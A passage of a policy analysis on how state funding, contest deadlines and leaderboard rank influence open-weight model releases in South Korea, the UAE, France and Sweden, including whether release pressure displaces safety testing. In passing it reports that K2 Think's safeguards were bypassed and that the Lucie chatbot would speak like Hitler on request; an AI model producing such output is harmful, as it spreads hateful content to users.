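| AAII | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 11.9 |
| NIA tests | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 8.4 |
| Citizens | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | 65.8 |

Upstage finished with 69.9 points and LG with 69.0, while Motif was eliminated, 3.2 points behind LG. Motif scored 4.0 points higher than LG on the benchmarks, but LG scored 2.4 points higher with the experts and, by subtraction, about 4.8 points higher with the users. In line with these scores, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung attributed Motif's defeat to usability and applicability. He also said that the citizens' panel had not changed the outcome, and Motif would indeed have come last even with the panel's highest score of 7.6.

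To stay in the contest despite the users' verdict, Motif, a start-up with 30 developers, needed to make up 3.2 programme points. Doing so on the index alone would have taken 12.8 more index points, for a score of about 60. OpenAI's GPT 5.6, one of the leading closed models at the time, had 61.

The three surviving teams each went from 768 B200s to about 1,000, and Money Today puts the rental budget at roughly 40 billion won per team. Motif, the best-ranked team, lost its support and received no special help afterwards. This counts against the first link in the theory, which predicts that support follows rank, and it rules out the idea that the ministry simply pays for leaderboard places.

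The leaderboard may still have influenced the teams despite this result. They prepared their models before anyone knew the results, and they knew that a quarter of the marks would come from benchmarks of this sort. A team close to elimination had reason to pursue every index point. The surprise may matter more for the next round, since the three remaining teams have now seen that a 16-point lead on the index did not save a rival whose model users liked least.

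### The objection and the overfitting allegation

Motif accepted the decision but challenged it nine days later. It asked for the detailed scores and the reasons behind the experts' marks, and asked whether users had tested the models without knowing who made them. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company said it was not trying to get back into the contest. 유 suspects that it had its future model business in mind. If so, the rank still mattered to Motif even though it could no longer earn the company any GPUs, and publicly placing last was harmful.

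The sharpest complaint came from Motif, which said that the scoring had shrunk its lead over LG from 16 index points to about 4. Lee defended the shrinkage as a sensible correction, because nobody can say exactly what a gap in index points means. Both descriptions are a little misleading, because the ministry applied no special compression. It multiplied every index score by 0.25, which reduces a 16-point gap to 4 points.

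The ministry could also reasonably have given all 25 points to the best of the four models and scaled the rest in proportion. Based on the published totals and the rounded index scores, SK Telecom and Upstage would then have finished on about 80, Motif on 78.9 and LG on 77.6, so LG would have been eliminated instead. Even with the same 25-point weight, a leaderboard's effect on funding can therefore depend on how its scores are converted into points, which few people outside the contest would think to ask about.

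A more serious accusation concerned Motif's score. Before the results came out, some in the industry suspected one team of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to the tests without making it better in general. 이 writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the AAII. Motif said it had done no separate training to raise its score, and nobody has confirmed any cheating. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. Ryu reported in Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026) that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of overfitting or memorisation, and that the allegation had not affected the marks.

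That reply is only partly reassuring, because a lack of evidence is weaker than proof of a clean score, particularly when the investigator cannot go through all the training data. Artificial Analysis also had some interest in the reputation of its own index. However, Motif's low user ratings do not prove the charge, since users may dislike a capable model because it is slow, awkward or unfamiliar. Motif also came last in NIA's tests, but the teams' scores were very close.

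이 focuses more on the incentive than on Motif's guilt, arguing that once a ministry attaches points to an outside index, the index becomes a policy goal and teams will aim at it. Artificial Analysis regularly changes its tests to make this harder, but the ministry had put the index into a fixed scoring table and published the table beforehand. If the AAII had decided everything, 이 expects that all the teams would have worked on nothing else and the state would have spent hundreds of billions of won to raise its rank on a private company's leaderboard. 이 still considers 25 points a defensible weight, and mainly blames the government for explaining its flexible criteria only afterwards. 이 also concedes that written marks from ten experts are a thin basis for 35 points.

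The government rejected Motif's objection on 10 September. 김 (2026) reports in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* that the notice gave no reasons and that the ministry promised to explain them to the company separately.

### The reporting date and the open release

The contest gives clearer evidence about the timing of a release than about the decision to make one. In February the ministry set the end of June as the development deadline for LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. It gave Motif, which had started late, until the end of July so that all four would have the same time to build. Evaluation was to begin in early August.

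On 21 July Motif announced that a preview of Motif 3 had scored 44 on the AAII, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 and behind only two other open-weight models. The company openly planned to release the final version as open source in early August to fit the project's reporting schedule, according to *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* (서, 2026). The funder's schedule therefore determined when the weights of a 314-billion-parameter model would become permanently available to everyone.

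By 11 August the ministry was describing the four teams' models as already open source. It did so in a statement about Epoch AI, an American non-profit research organisation that had added all four to its list of "notable" AI models. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's account of the statement, adds that only the United States, China and South Korea had models from 2026 on the list. Being listed does not give a model a rank, but Stanford University's yearly *AI Index* uses the list to compare countries. Four listed models therefore help South Korea more in that comparison than one would. Bae had already cited the index's count, which rose from one Korean model for 2024 to eight for 2025, to show that the country was "on course" for the top three, according to The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*.

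The contest deadline, rather than Motif's rank, probably set the release date. The AAII does not require open weights, and Motif had its score of 44 before it released the final weights. A funding contest with the same deadline but no leaderboard would presumably have led Motif to release them in the same fortnight. Motif also had a commercial reason to follow up the July publicity quickly, because it wanted to enter the market for open models. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the second link, in which the funder's schedule determines when weights are released and a leaderboard score is part of what the funder assesses on that schedule.

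The schedule is also relevant to the third link, but it shows only that safety testing could have been crowded out. If Motif used its full development time, it had at most 11 days between finishing the model and the ministry's statement, which is little time for a dangerous-capability test whose result could still stop the release. However, the company could have tested the preview in July and then checked only what had changed. The other three teams had about a month more between their development deadline and the evaluation. If time pressure alone displaced testing, Motif should have tested least. Comparing the four teams' safety documents would be a fair check of that, although Motif was also much smaller than LG or SK Telecom and would probably have had fewer safety staff on any schedule.

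### The doubts of autumn 2026 and the frontier programme

Bae began to question the contest on the day Motif's objection became public. He said that an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a technology that changed every three to six months. His policy chief, Kim, said that the third round would use a "moving target", with criteria that the ministry would work out with the teams (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). This may make it harder to tune a model to the test. It also lets the companies help choose what the state rewards, and they have no obvious reason to ask for stricter safety scoring.

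By late September the project was in doubt. There were reports that the ministry might drop the final evaluation, or set up a special company to build one frontier model, on a level with the best in the world. Bae answered on Facebook that the third round would go ahead and that South Korea should pursue frontier AI as well. The ministry said it had not decided to end the project or create the company. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, quotes an industry figure who had worried from the start that the public would take elimination as a sign of poor technology. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

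In October the ministry confirmed that it would do both. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), some 39 times the 120 billion won budgeted for renting the three surviving teams' GPUs. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that Bae now wants the existing project to bring its models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world. This aim is more modest than 95 percent of the frontier, and Motif had already met it, but it is still demanding for the remaining teams. They scored between 31 and 37 in August, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 44 in July, possibly on a slightly different version of the index.

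The two programmes may treat open weights differently. The first project rewarded openness because start-ups and universities were supposed to build on the results. Bae argued for the second after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how fast capabilities were advancing, saying it was needed to solve problems that people could not solve before and to respond to cybersecurity threats. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University urged the government to define the frontier programme's goals first, which suggests that its terms, including any on openness and safety testing, were still unsettled in October. Those terms will matter more than they did for Motif 3, because a model strong enough to help defend a country's networks could probably also help someone attack them. Its marginal risk would be harder to dismiss than that of a model 16 points behind the leader.

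## Release histories in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates funds its labs directly and has published nothing comparable to South Korea's scoring rules, which show how much a leaderboard point counted. Evidence of how much rank mattered therefore has to come from release dates, licences and officials' statements at each launch. Two institutions have released models often enough to show a pattern. TII has published Falcon models since 2023. MBZUAI, which launched its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in May 2025, publishes the K2 family. Neither lab faced a contest deadline, so both could choose their own release dates.

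| Date | Family | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | Falcon | TII releases Falcon 40B under a licence with royalties |
| 29 May 2023 | Falcon | TII announces first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard |
| 31 May 2023 | Falcon | TII drops the royalties |
| 6 September 2023 | Falcon | TII releases Falcon 180B under its own licence |
| December 2024 | Falcon | TII releases Falcon 3, with 1 to 10 billion parameters |
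| 21 May 2025 | Falcon | TII launches Falcon-H1 and Falcon Arabic |
| 9 September 2025 | K2 | MBZUAI releases K2 Think |
| 5 December 2025 | K2 | MBZUAI releases K2-V2 |
| 5 January 2026 | Falcon | TII releases Falcon-H1 Arabic and Falcon-H1R |
| 27 January 2026 | K2 | MBZUAI releases K2 Think V2 |
| 3 September 2026 | K2 | MBZUAI releases the six K2 Horizon models |
| 6 October 2026 | Falcon | TII introduces Falcon-Emirati |

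### Falcon 40B and the dropped royalties

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023) dates the first work on Falcon's software to August 2022 and the start of training to that December. Hugging Face opened its leaderboard in 2023, so the leaderboard cannot be why Abu Dhabi paid for the models, but it could still have affected what TII did with them. TII unveiled Falcon in March 2023 but released the weights of the 40-billion-parameter model only in late May. That looks a little like a lab publishing weights it had kept closed once a ranking required them, which is one sign that rank has changed a release.

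The launch statement gives this reading little support. The version from the Abu Dhabi Media Office does not mention Hugging Face's leaderboard. It emphasizes efficiency instead, saying that TII trained Falcon with 75 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3. It says the weights were opened so that researchers and small companies could adapt the model more easily. TII also invited proposals for applications and promised the best ones computing power through the commercial arm of its parent council. It must have prepared that scheme before it had a leaderboard rank to announce.

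The statement cited one ranking, a United Nations index of countries' readiness for new technologies, in which the UAE had risen five places to 37th of 166 and was the top Arab country. It also said Falcon would "boost the UAE's credentials as a mainstream AI player". The interest in national standing therefore predated Falcon's appearance on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

TII described Falcon 40B as open source from the first day, but its original licence obliged commercial users to pay royalties. TII warned in the licence text that the terms differed from other "open source" licences, and defined commercial use as any use from which the user could reasonably expect direct revenue. TII announced the model's first-place ranking in *UAE’s Falcon 40B, World’s Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute*. Two days later, on 31 May, it replaced the licence with Apache 2.0, a standard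 licence that allows commercial use without payment.

TII may have switched to a free licence because its model had reached first place. The ranking had brought developers' attention, and a free licence would help TII turn that attention into users before another model took the top spot. TII attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". The two explanations are compatible, because first place would itself have increased demand. But the demand could also have come from developers who had been promised an open-source model and then found a royalty clause, in which case TII might have made the same change without any ranking.

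Two days is also a short time for a government institute to agree on new licence terms, so the decision may well be older than the announcement of 29 May. The ranking could still have influenced it, since TII could have seen its score earlier. The order of the two press releases can't settle the matter, but dated drafts of the licence would help.

The leaderboard did not require the change. Hugging Face ranked models that it could download and run, regardless of licence fees, and Falcon had reached first place with the royalty clause still in force. The weights had also been public for about six days, so the new terms could not have caused anyone to skip a test that should have come before the release. At most, the episode could show that rank influenced the terms of a release that had already happened, which is a much weaker claim than the second link.

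### Falcon 180B

The next release, Falcon 180B, offers a rough check on the licence question because it also reached first place, but under TII's own licence. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) put the rank in its first bullet point and said the release "strengthens the UAE's dominance in AI". TII had adapted the licence from Apache 2.0, and Almazrouei and colleagues list it as a "responsible use license".

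The stricter terms annoyed some people who had liked the first release. A user in the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* was disappointed that TII had gone back to restrictive licensing after a successful open launch. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* called the new label, "open access", confusing because the phrase normally refers to academic publishing. Rank alone does not explain the licences, since TII's model took first place in both May and September but had stricter terms the second time. TII may have needed the goodwill less by then, or wanted more control over a model that had taken about 15 times as much computing power to train.

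TII said on 25 May that Falcon 180B was on track, four days before it announced first place for its smaller model, so the ranking does not explain why Falcon 180B exists. TII released the larger model in September, as part of a plan it had made before it knew how well Falcon would do. The plan had no public date, though, so the ranking could still have sped up the last few weeks before the release.

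Falcon's high scores are weak evidence that TII aimed at the leaderboard. The team chose Falcon's training data and design by comparing small trial models on standard tests, partly with software from the research group EleutherAI that Hugging Face also used for its leaderboard. Two of the leaderboard's four tests, on school science questions and common-sense inference, also appear in the Falcon paper's comparisons. TII had therefore been selecting for something close to the leaderboard's average before the leaderboard existed. Almazrouei and colleagues also write that specialised data would probably have raised the score on MMLU, another of the four tests, which suggests that the team had not trained for it.

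Some of TII's stated reasons for openness fit these early releases well. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the Advanced Technology Research Council, said at the launch of Falcon 180B that AI's impact on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few". Someone who believes this has a reason to publish a model's weights whether or not the model ranks on a leaderboard. Almazrouei and colleagues argue that open research also lets more people work on the safety and reliability of models.

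When TII released Falcon 180B in 2023, it listed English, German, Spanish and French as the model's main languages and seven more in which its abilities were limited. Arabic was not among them, although officials now present it as central to Falcon. The same team had already launched a large Arabic model, NOOR, in 2022. TII aimed its flagship at an international audience, and the leaderboard's tests were also in English. Either a wish to rank highly or a wish to be useful to as many developers as possible would explain that choice.

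### From the general leaderboard to Arabic

TII released Falcon 3 in December 2024, about three months before the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models. The closure is a useful test of the second link, because if the leaderboard had been TII's reason for publishing weights, the lab should have published fewer of them afterward. Instead, about ten weeks after the closure, it launched Falcon-H1 in six versions, from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. TII researcher Hakim Hacid told Inc. Arabia that the small versions would suit devices where privacy and speed matter. A lab that cared only about ranking first would have had little reason to build most of the six versions.

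TII launched Falcon Arabic at the same time. The New Arab's *UAE unveils new Arabic-language AI model, expands Falcon project* notes that Donald Trump had visited Abu Dhabi the week before, when the United States and the UAE signed an agreement on AI. TII could have picked the launch day to benefit from the attention, though it could not have trained a family of models in a week. If TII chose the date for that reason, a search for links between releases and leaderboards would miss the influence of diplomacy.

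Interest in rank continued after the leaderboard ended. Al Bannai said he was proud to bring Arabic to Falcon at last, and "prouder still" that the Arab world's best-performing model came from the UAE. In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1 Arabic, which ranked first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, according to TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*. The same day, TII released Falcon-H1R, a small reasoning model that it described in a press release as the best of its size in the world.

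TII seems to have taken some care over the Arabic scores. Its *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) reports a score of about 75 percent for the largest version, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has twice as many parameters. TII ran the tests with faster software than the leaderboard used and warned that this could change a score by up to about a point. It also gave ALLaM, a rival Arabic model, a higher score than the leaderboard did, because it had tested a newer version. TII wrote that the new release was meant to fix weaknesses that users of the earlier Arabic model had pointed out in long documents, dialects and mathematics.

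In October, TII went further in the same direction with Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect. It is built on Falcon-H1 Arabic and available through TII's Falcon Chat service. The news agency WAM (2026), in *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي"*, reports that the model scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of everyday speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry, and beat every open model in the comparison. TII had introduced Alyah itself in January, which weakens the claim, although probably few people outside the UAE would have written a test for the dialect.

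TII's claims had narrowed from all open models to models of one size, then to one language and one dialect. Bisbee and colleagues' theory may explain this, since it implies that a ranking should attract those who can reach a notable place in it. By 2026 the top of a general index was probably out of reach for a lab whose largest new models had 34 billion parameters, but first place in Arabic was not. The change also served Arabic speakers better. On the general leaderboard, TII had to choose between ranking high and serving Arabic speakers. On an Arabic leaderboard the same work does both, so outsiders can no longer tell from what the lab builds which aim it is pursuing.

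Fewer developers compete to build the best model of Emirati dialect, so a lab that delays its release by six weeks for testing is less likely to lose its place. If competition for rank ever led TII to rush its releases, the pressure was probably stronger in 2023 than in 2026.

### K2 Think and K2-V2

MBZUAI published complete training records before it had a leading model to promote. In 2024 it released K2-65B, which it describes as the first foundation model that outsiders could fully reproduce. It emphasized competitive performance much more in the next K2 release. When MBZUAI (2025) launched K2 Think with the Abu Dhabi company G42, it said that the 32-billion-parameter model led all open-source models in mathematics and outperformed others 20 times its size. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the university's trustees, spoke of a "new global benchmark", and the university said that such work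 could make Abu Dhabi a global leader in AI. Outside researchers later disputed the scores, and others bypassed the model's safeguards.

K2-V2 followed 87 days later, with 70 billion parameters and a different emphasis. Much of MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) describes what the lab had published, including the training data or its exact composition, the training logs, and checkpoints from the middle of training. Other researchers can use these checkpoints to adapt the model to a new field without guessing what it has already learned. The university called K2-V2 the strongest fully open model, but it also admitted that Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MMLU, one of the best-known tests, which few labs would volunteer if they were writing only to win a ranking.

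K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI released in January 2026 after further training of K2-V2, combined the two approaches. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) includes a chart of test results that colours each model's bar by country of origin. Artificial Analysis had independently tested the model and scored it 4 points above K2-V2 on its main index. K2 Think V2 also tied for first place with K2-V2 and Olmo 3 on the company's separate Openness Index. Labs could therefore be ranked for openness too, which makes the motives harder to separate. But MBZUAI had already adopted openness by 2024, with the less celebrated K2-65B.

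The lab can also arrange for a ranking before it publishes. The January launch post included scores from Artificial Analysis, which must have finished its tests by then. MBZUAI also described its safety evaluation as a final step "prior to release". The lab had just been through a launch with disputed scores and broken safeguards, and such a public failure can give a lab a selfish reason to check more carefully next time. This connection is a guess, since MBZUAI didn't give its reason.

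Independence from foreign suppliers was more prominent in this launch than in the earlier ones. MBZUAI (2026) and its partners called the model a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty" and the first K2 Think to be open end to end, starting with the pre-training data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the September 2025 launch, when the university called the original K2 Think fully open source, including its training data. The later statement implies that the first version depended on a base model whose training data MBZUAI could not publish.

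### K2 Horizon

On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis gave the largest a score of 47 on the AAII the same day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) quotes the company as saying this was 30 points above the model's predecessor, which implies that the predecessor scored about 17. The jump may slightly exaggerate one year's progress, because the new model is more than five times as large as its predecessor, K2 Think V2.

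Motif 3 had scored 47 in August, probably on the same version of the index, so MBZUAI could have claimed to match South Korea's best-ranked model. But in its launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) named no leaderboard and gave no AAII score. It called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history and said that it "cements the UAE's leadership" in building advanced AI that national institutions share with the world. It did claim that the three smallest models had the best results in their size classes. The lab plainly seeks national prestige in this statement, but mainly through openness and size, and only partly through scores.

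Fully open releases also face less competition, because few developers publish all their training data. MBZUAI could probably have waited some weeks without losing the title of largest fully open release. Waiting would have been riskier for the claims about small models, which other labs release often.

MBZUAI said at launch that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology, but the full release took longer. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the licence was in order but the promised training data were still missing. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), is dated 16 November, more than ten weeks after the weights were released. By then the data were available, along with 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs.

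A lab in a hurry to announce its model might publish the weights first and the documents later. The size of the training data could also explain the delay. The data take up 21.6 terabytes, about 23 times as much as the final weights of all six models, and need far more preparation. According to Cornelißen, the launch also coincided with a bigger announcement from OpenAI, so if MBZUAI chose the day for publicity, the timing was unlucky. The delay matters for the third link mainly because the safety chapter is in the November report, and the report's date cannot show whether the lab had finished those tests by September.

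### Eric Xing's case for openness

Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president and IFM's founder, makes a case for full openness that does not depend on any ranking. tbreak quotes him as saying, "Open source is much more than open weights." Scientists make progress by repeating and improving on one another's work, which requires the data and the method. Someone with only the weights can use and alter a model but can't find out which decision in training made it good. Paid access to a closed model allows even less. If AI research is to work like other sciences, at least some capable models must come with their complete records.

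The K2 releases show that IFM acts on this argument even when this puts it at a disadvantage. For K2 Horizon, it trained two pairs of models on identical batches of data, and each pair lets researchers study the effect of a model's size or design with the training data held constant. Rivals can use all of this, including the software that generated about 10 trillion tokens of artificial training text, to build models that outrank K2. The AAII gives no points for any of it. A lab that wanted only a high ranking could have uploaded only the final weights, which total less than a terabyte.

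The argument has limits. Very few institutions could afford to repeat the training of the 375-billion-parameter flagship model, so its release is more useful for inspection than for reproduction, though more institutions could repeat the training of the smallest model. Inspection also starts only after release, when nobody can recall the weights, so it cannot replace testing before release. The argument gives no reason to hurry, since a complete record is as useful to science in November as in September. Xing's principle can therefore explain why IFM publishes, but not its choice of date.

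Xing also wants the release to show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", as he told Reuters in an interview carried in The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). A fully open model with poor scores would suggest the opposite, so IFM has reason to pursue good results for the sake of openness. From outside, this looks much the same as pursuing them for prestige. A weak model would help distinguish the two motives, because a lab that believed in openness for its own sake would still publish it. K2-V2, released with an acknowledged loss on MMLU, is a mild example.

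### What the other motives explain

UAE officials and researchers give other reasons for these models, but some are reasons to build a model rather than to give it away. The table shows how each motive relates to the two decisions in the second link.

| Motive | Does it require open weights? | Does it favour an early date? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible science | Yes, together with data and code | No |
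| Attracting researchers | It helps, because they can study the work | Somewhat, since new results draw more attention |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | No, a government can own a closed model | Only if supplies are at risk |
| Serving Arabic speakers | No, though others can then adapt the model | Somewhat, if existing models serve them badly |
| Leaderboard prestige | Yes on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but not on the AAII | Yes |

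Al Bannai's remarks about Falcon-Emirati illustrate the third motive. He said that owning such capabilities gives the UAE real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. That explains why a government would pay for a model, but the UAE would have the same freedom if TII had never published any weights. Commercial reasons come closer to explaining why it released them. In *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, Combs connects the country's AI effort to its attempt to rely less on oil and gas, and free models may attract companies and investors who would otherwise not have considered Abu Dhabi.

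Talent and prestige are hard to separate. MBZUAI says IFM's offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris let it draw on the leading centres of AI research. Researchers who can choose their employer want to work on models their peers respect, and a high leaderboard score is a quick way to earn that respect. A university would probably care about its rank for this reason even if no minister paid attention to it.

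### Rank or programme

Most of the release dates fit a planned programme better than a pursuit of leaderboard rank. TII had announced Falcon 180B before it knew that Falcon 40B would rank first. In December 2025 MBZUAI said it had left room in K2-V2 for further training by reinforcement learning, and it released the further-trained model in January. It then promised fully open models "across all scales", and published six sizes in September. The gaps between K2 releases were 87, 53 and 219 days, as one might expect from a lab that publishes when its work is ready. But these promises didn't include release dates. Committing to a date before knowing the scores would have been stronger evidence, and neither lab did so.

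Both labs also published models that could not have led a general leaderboard. TII released versions of Falcon with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters alongside the 40-billion one. This counts against the idea that the labs release weights only to rank highly, although outsiders cannot know whether they have withheld other weaker models.

On the first link, the UAE's evidence consists of statements rather than rules like South Korea's. The people who praise the rankings do hold positions close to the funding. Al Bannai heads the council that TII belongs to, and Al Mubarak chairs MBZUAI's trustees and is a member of Abu Dhabi's AI and advanced technology council. In *Falcon 40B*, a later account of the launch, TII credited the leaderboard place with giving the UAE a seat "among the world's most advanced AI nations". However, none of these statements makes a budget depend on a score. TII kept releasing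 models after it stopped claiming first place among all open ones, so it evidently did not lose its support along with its rank.

For the third link, the most important fact is that TII had no deadline. Motif had days between finishing its model and the state's evaluation, but TII showed Falcon to the public in March 2023 and released the weights about two months later. Even if the model still needed work in March, that was probably enough time for some safety testing. If TII did little testing, a lack of staff or of anyone asking for the tests is a more likely reason than time pressure from the leaderboard.

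## Release histories in France, Sweden, Switzerland, India and China

Political events, like leaderboards, can hurry a lab. Governments hold summits and launch programmes, and a minister who wants to show a home-grown model on the day creates a deadline unrelated to leaderboard scores. The two pressures should produce different release patterns. A lab that wants a leaderboard place should hurry when its competitors do, whereas a summit sets a common date, so labs with no other connection should launch in the same week. A demonstration is also enough for a politician, so the weights may follow later or not at all.

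Publicly supported labs in France, Sweden, Switzerland, India and China offer five chances to look for these traces.

### Lucie's weights and Lucie's chatbot

Lucie is both a set of model weights and a public chatbot that ran on them. Linagora, a French open-source software company, led the work with OpenLLM-France, a community of researchers. They wanted a model that knew French history, politics and cooking as well as the language. A third of Lucie's training data was French, while all languages other than English made up 5 percent of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 (Lorré, 2025, *Lucie 7B*).

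The state helped with computing and funding. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on the public supercomputer Jean Zay from September to December 2024. BPI France, the public investment bank, also funds OpenLLM France, a two-year project to adapt such models for education. Lorré puts the project's cost at €10.5 million and dates its kick-off meeting to 21 January 2025.

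OpenLLM-France released model weights before the chatbot opened. The file history of its *Lucie-7B* shows that the team uploaded the final base model around the turn of the year. Its *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct*, which covers a version tuned to follow instructions, was online by 17 January, so outsiders could probably download that version before the chatbot opened too. The developers wrote on the card that they had not trained the model for programming or optimised it for mathematics, and they listed no safety test.

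Linagora opened the Lucie chatbot on Thursday 23 January for a one-month trial, according to Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). It closed the site two days later. Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, reports that users had found answers that treated cow's eggs as real and gave 5 × (3 + 2) as 17. Most of the errors were only embarrassing, but Sugy (2025), in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, adds that the chatbot would talk like Adolf Hitler if a user asked it to. Even a short content-safety test would probably have caught that.

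Leaderboard rank is a poor explanation for the early launch. The Open LLM Leaderboard was still accepting models that January, but it tested the weights directly, so a public chatbot could not have raised Lucie's score. A high rank was also out of reach. Lorré called Lucie state of the art in French but conceded that it trailed Llama 3 and Mistral 7B in English, the language of the leaderboard's tests. The team did care somewhat about scores, since it later replaced the first instruction-tuned version with one that did better on benchmarks.

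Prestige in a looser sense is harder to rule out. On 3 January Linagora published a statement about Lucie's logo, a woman in a blue, white and red shawl who stood for the model's "sovereign French personality". Linagora presumably chose the national colours to draw the country's attention to the model.

Linagora's own explanation was that it had admittedly been carried away by enthusiasm and had hoped to collect real conversations for further training. The second reason is believable because the first instruction-tuned version had been trained mostly on text generated by ChatGPT and Google's Gemma. In March, Lorré still listed an open test platform as future work. Private testers could have supplied some of the same data, though, and Linagora's general director, Michel-Marie Maudet, promised a private trial before any relaunch.

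The launch may also have been timed to a political deadline, although the kick-off of the state-funded project two days earlier fits the date better. President Macron was to host the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, where the French government planned to show AI projects from its France 2030 investment programme. France 2030 was also funding Lucie's developers, and a one-month trial that began on 23 January would have run through the summit. However, Linagora did not mention the summit in its explanation.

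The order of the work matters more for the third link. Gouvert and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as demonstrations and leave aligned versions, trained to behave as people want, to the new project. The chatbot therefore opened to the whole country when that project had barely begun. Linagora said it had known that the instruction training was only partial. Of the five histories, this one comes closest to displacement. The launch came before the training was finished and before users were warned, but nobody has shown that it came before a safety test Linagora had planned.

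Linagora closed the Lucie chatbot's website, but the project's download page, OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM*, continued to list the base weights long afterward.

The public failure brought political criticism. In the written question *Intelligence artificielle*, Tivoli, a member of parliament for the far-right National Rally, called the project a waste of public money and asked the government whether the state would end its partnership with the company. His party colleague Sabatou, in *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, considered the errors normal for a test phase but complained of left-wing bias and a lack of filters on sensitive historical topics.

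BPI France continued its support and funded a successor, described in OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1*. The developers added a training stage based on human preferences and advised users to test the model thoroughly before using it in industry, but again listed benchmarks and no safety test. If national ridicule did not end the team's funding, a low leaderboard place would hardly have done so, although BPI France had already committed for two years and may have had little choice.

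### GPT-SW3 and the ten-month wait

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built GPT-SW3 with the state research institute RISE and WASP, a Swedish research programme. GPT-SW3 is a family of models for Swedish and its neighbouring languages, trained on a supercomputer at Linköping University. The largest has 40 billion parameters, according to *GPT-SW3* (2023). AI Sweden said in its release announcement that the models were meant to support competitiveness and strengthen the welfare system.

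AI Sweden widened access to GPT-SW3 in stages. It first invited its partners to try an early version and look for limitations, including biases from the training data. In January 2023 it started what Lindholmen Science Park's *Sweden's first truly large-scale generative language model* (2023) calls a controlled pre-release. Organisations and individuals in Nordic language technology could apply if they had something to contribute. According to WASP's *Pre-release of GPT-SW3*, every applicant had to accept certain terms. On 16 November 2023 AI Sweden opened the models to everyone.

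AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 pre-release* explains that the developers were cautious because people could use the models to produce hateful or misleading text, and because the models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training text. AI Sweden's *Open release of GPT-SW3* repeats that the main aim had been to find problems in the models' behaviour and reduce hostile use. It says that feedback from the first users then made open release "the natural next step".

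The trial comes close to a pre-release safety evaluation, because it came before the open release and AI Sweden tied its decision to the result. It is less clear what the trial tested. AI Sweden's slides described the task as validating the models on practical language work, and the comments it chose to show were favourable. One participant thought that public bodies would need models they could run on their own computers. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether someone could use the model to produce propaganda, and vetted organisations are the least likely to try. A trial of this kind finds faults that honest users come across, but finding the rest would require hiring people to attack the model.

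WASP's pre-release announcement likened GPT-SW3 to the "much-discussed GPT-3". Ten months later, in November, WASP's *Open release of GPT-SW3* compared it with GPT-4. TII had meanwhile published Falcon 40B, a model of the same size as the largest GPT-SW3, and then Falcon 180B. The delay put GPT-SW3 at a disadvantage against newer models, so a lab that wanted a place on the general leaderboard would have had strong reason not to wait.

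But AI Sweden claimed to have the first truly large model for Swedish and was not competing for that place. No rival seemed about to take that distinction, so it risked little by waiting. The case therefore doesn't show how AI Sweden would have behaved with a competitor a few weeks behind.

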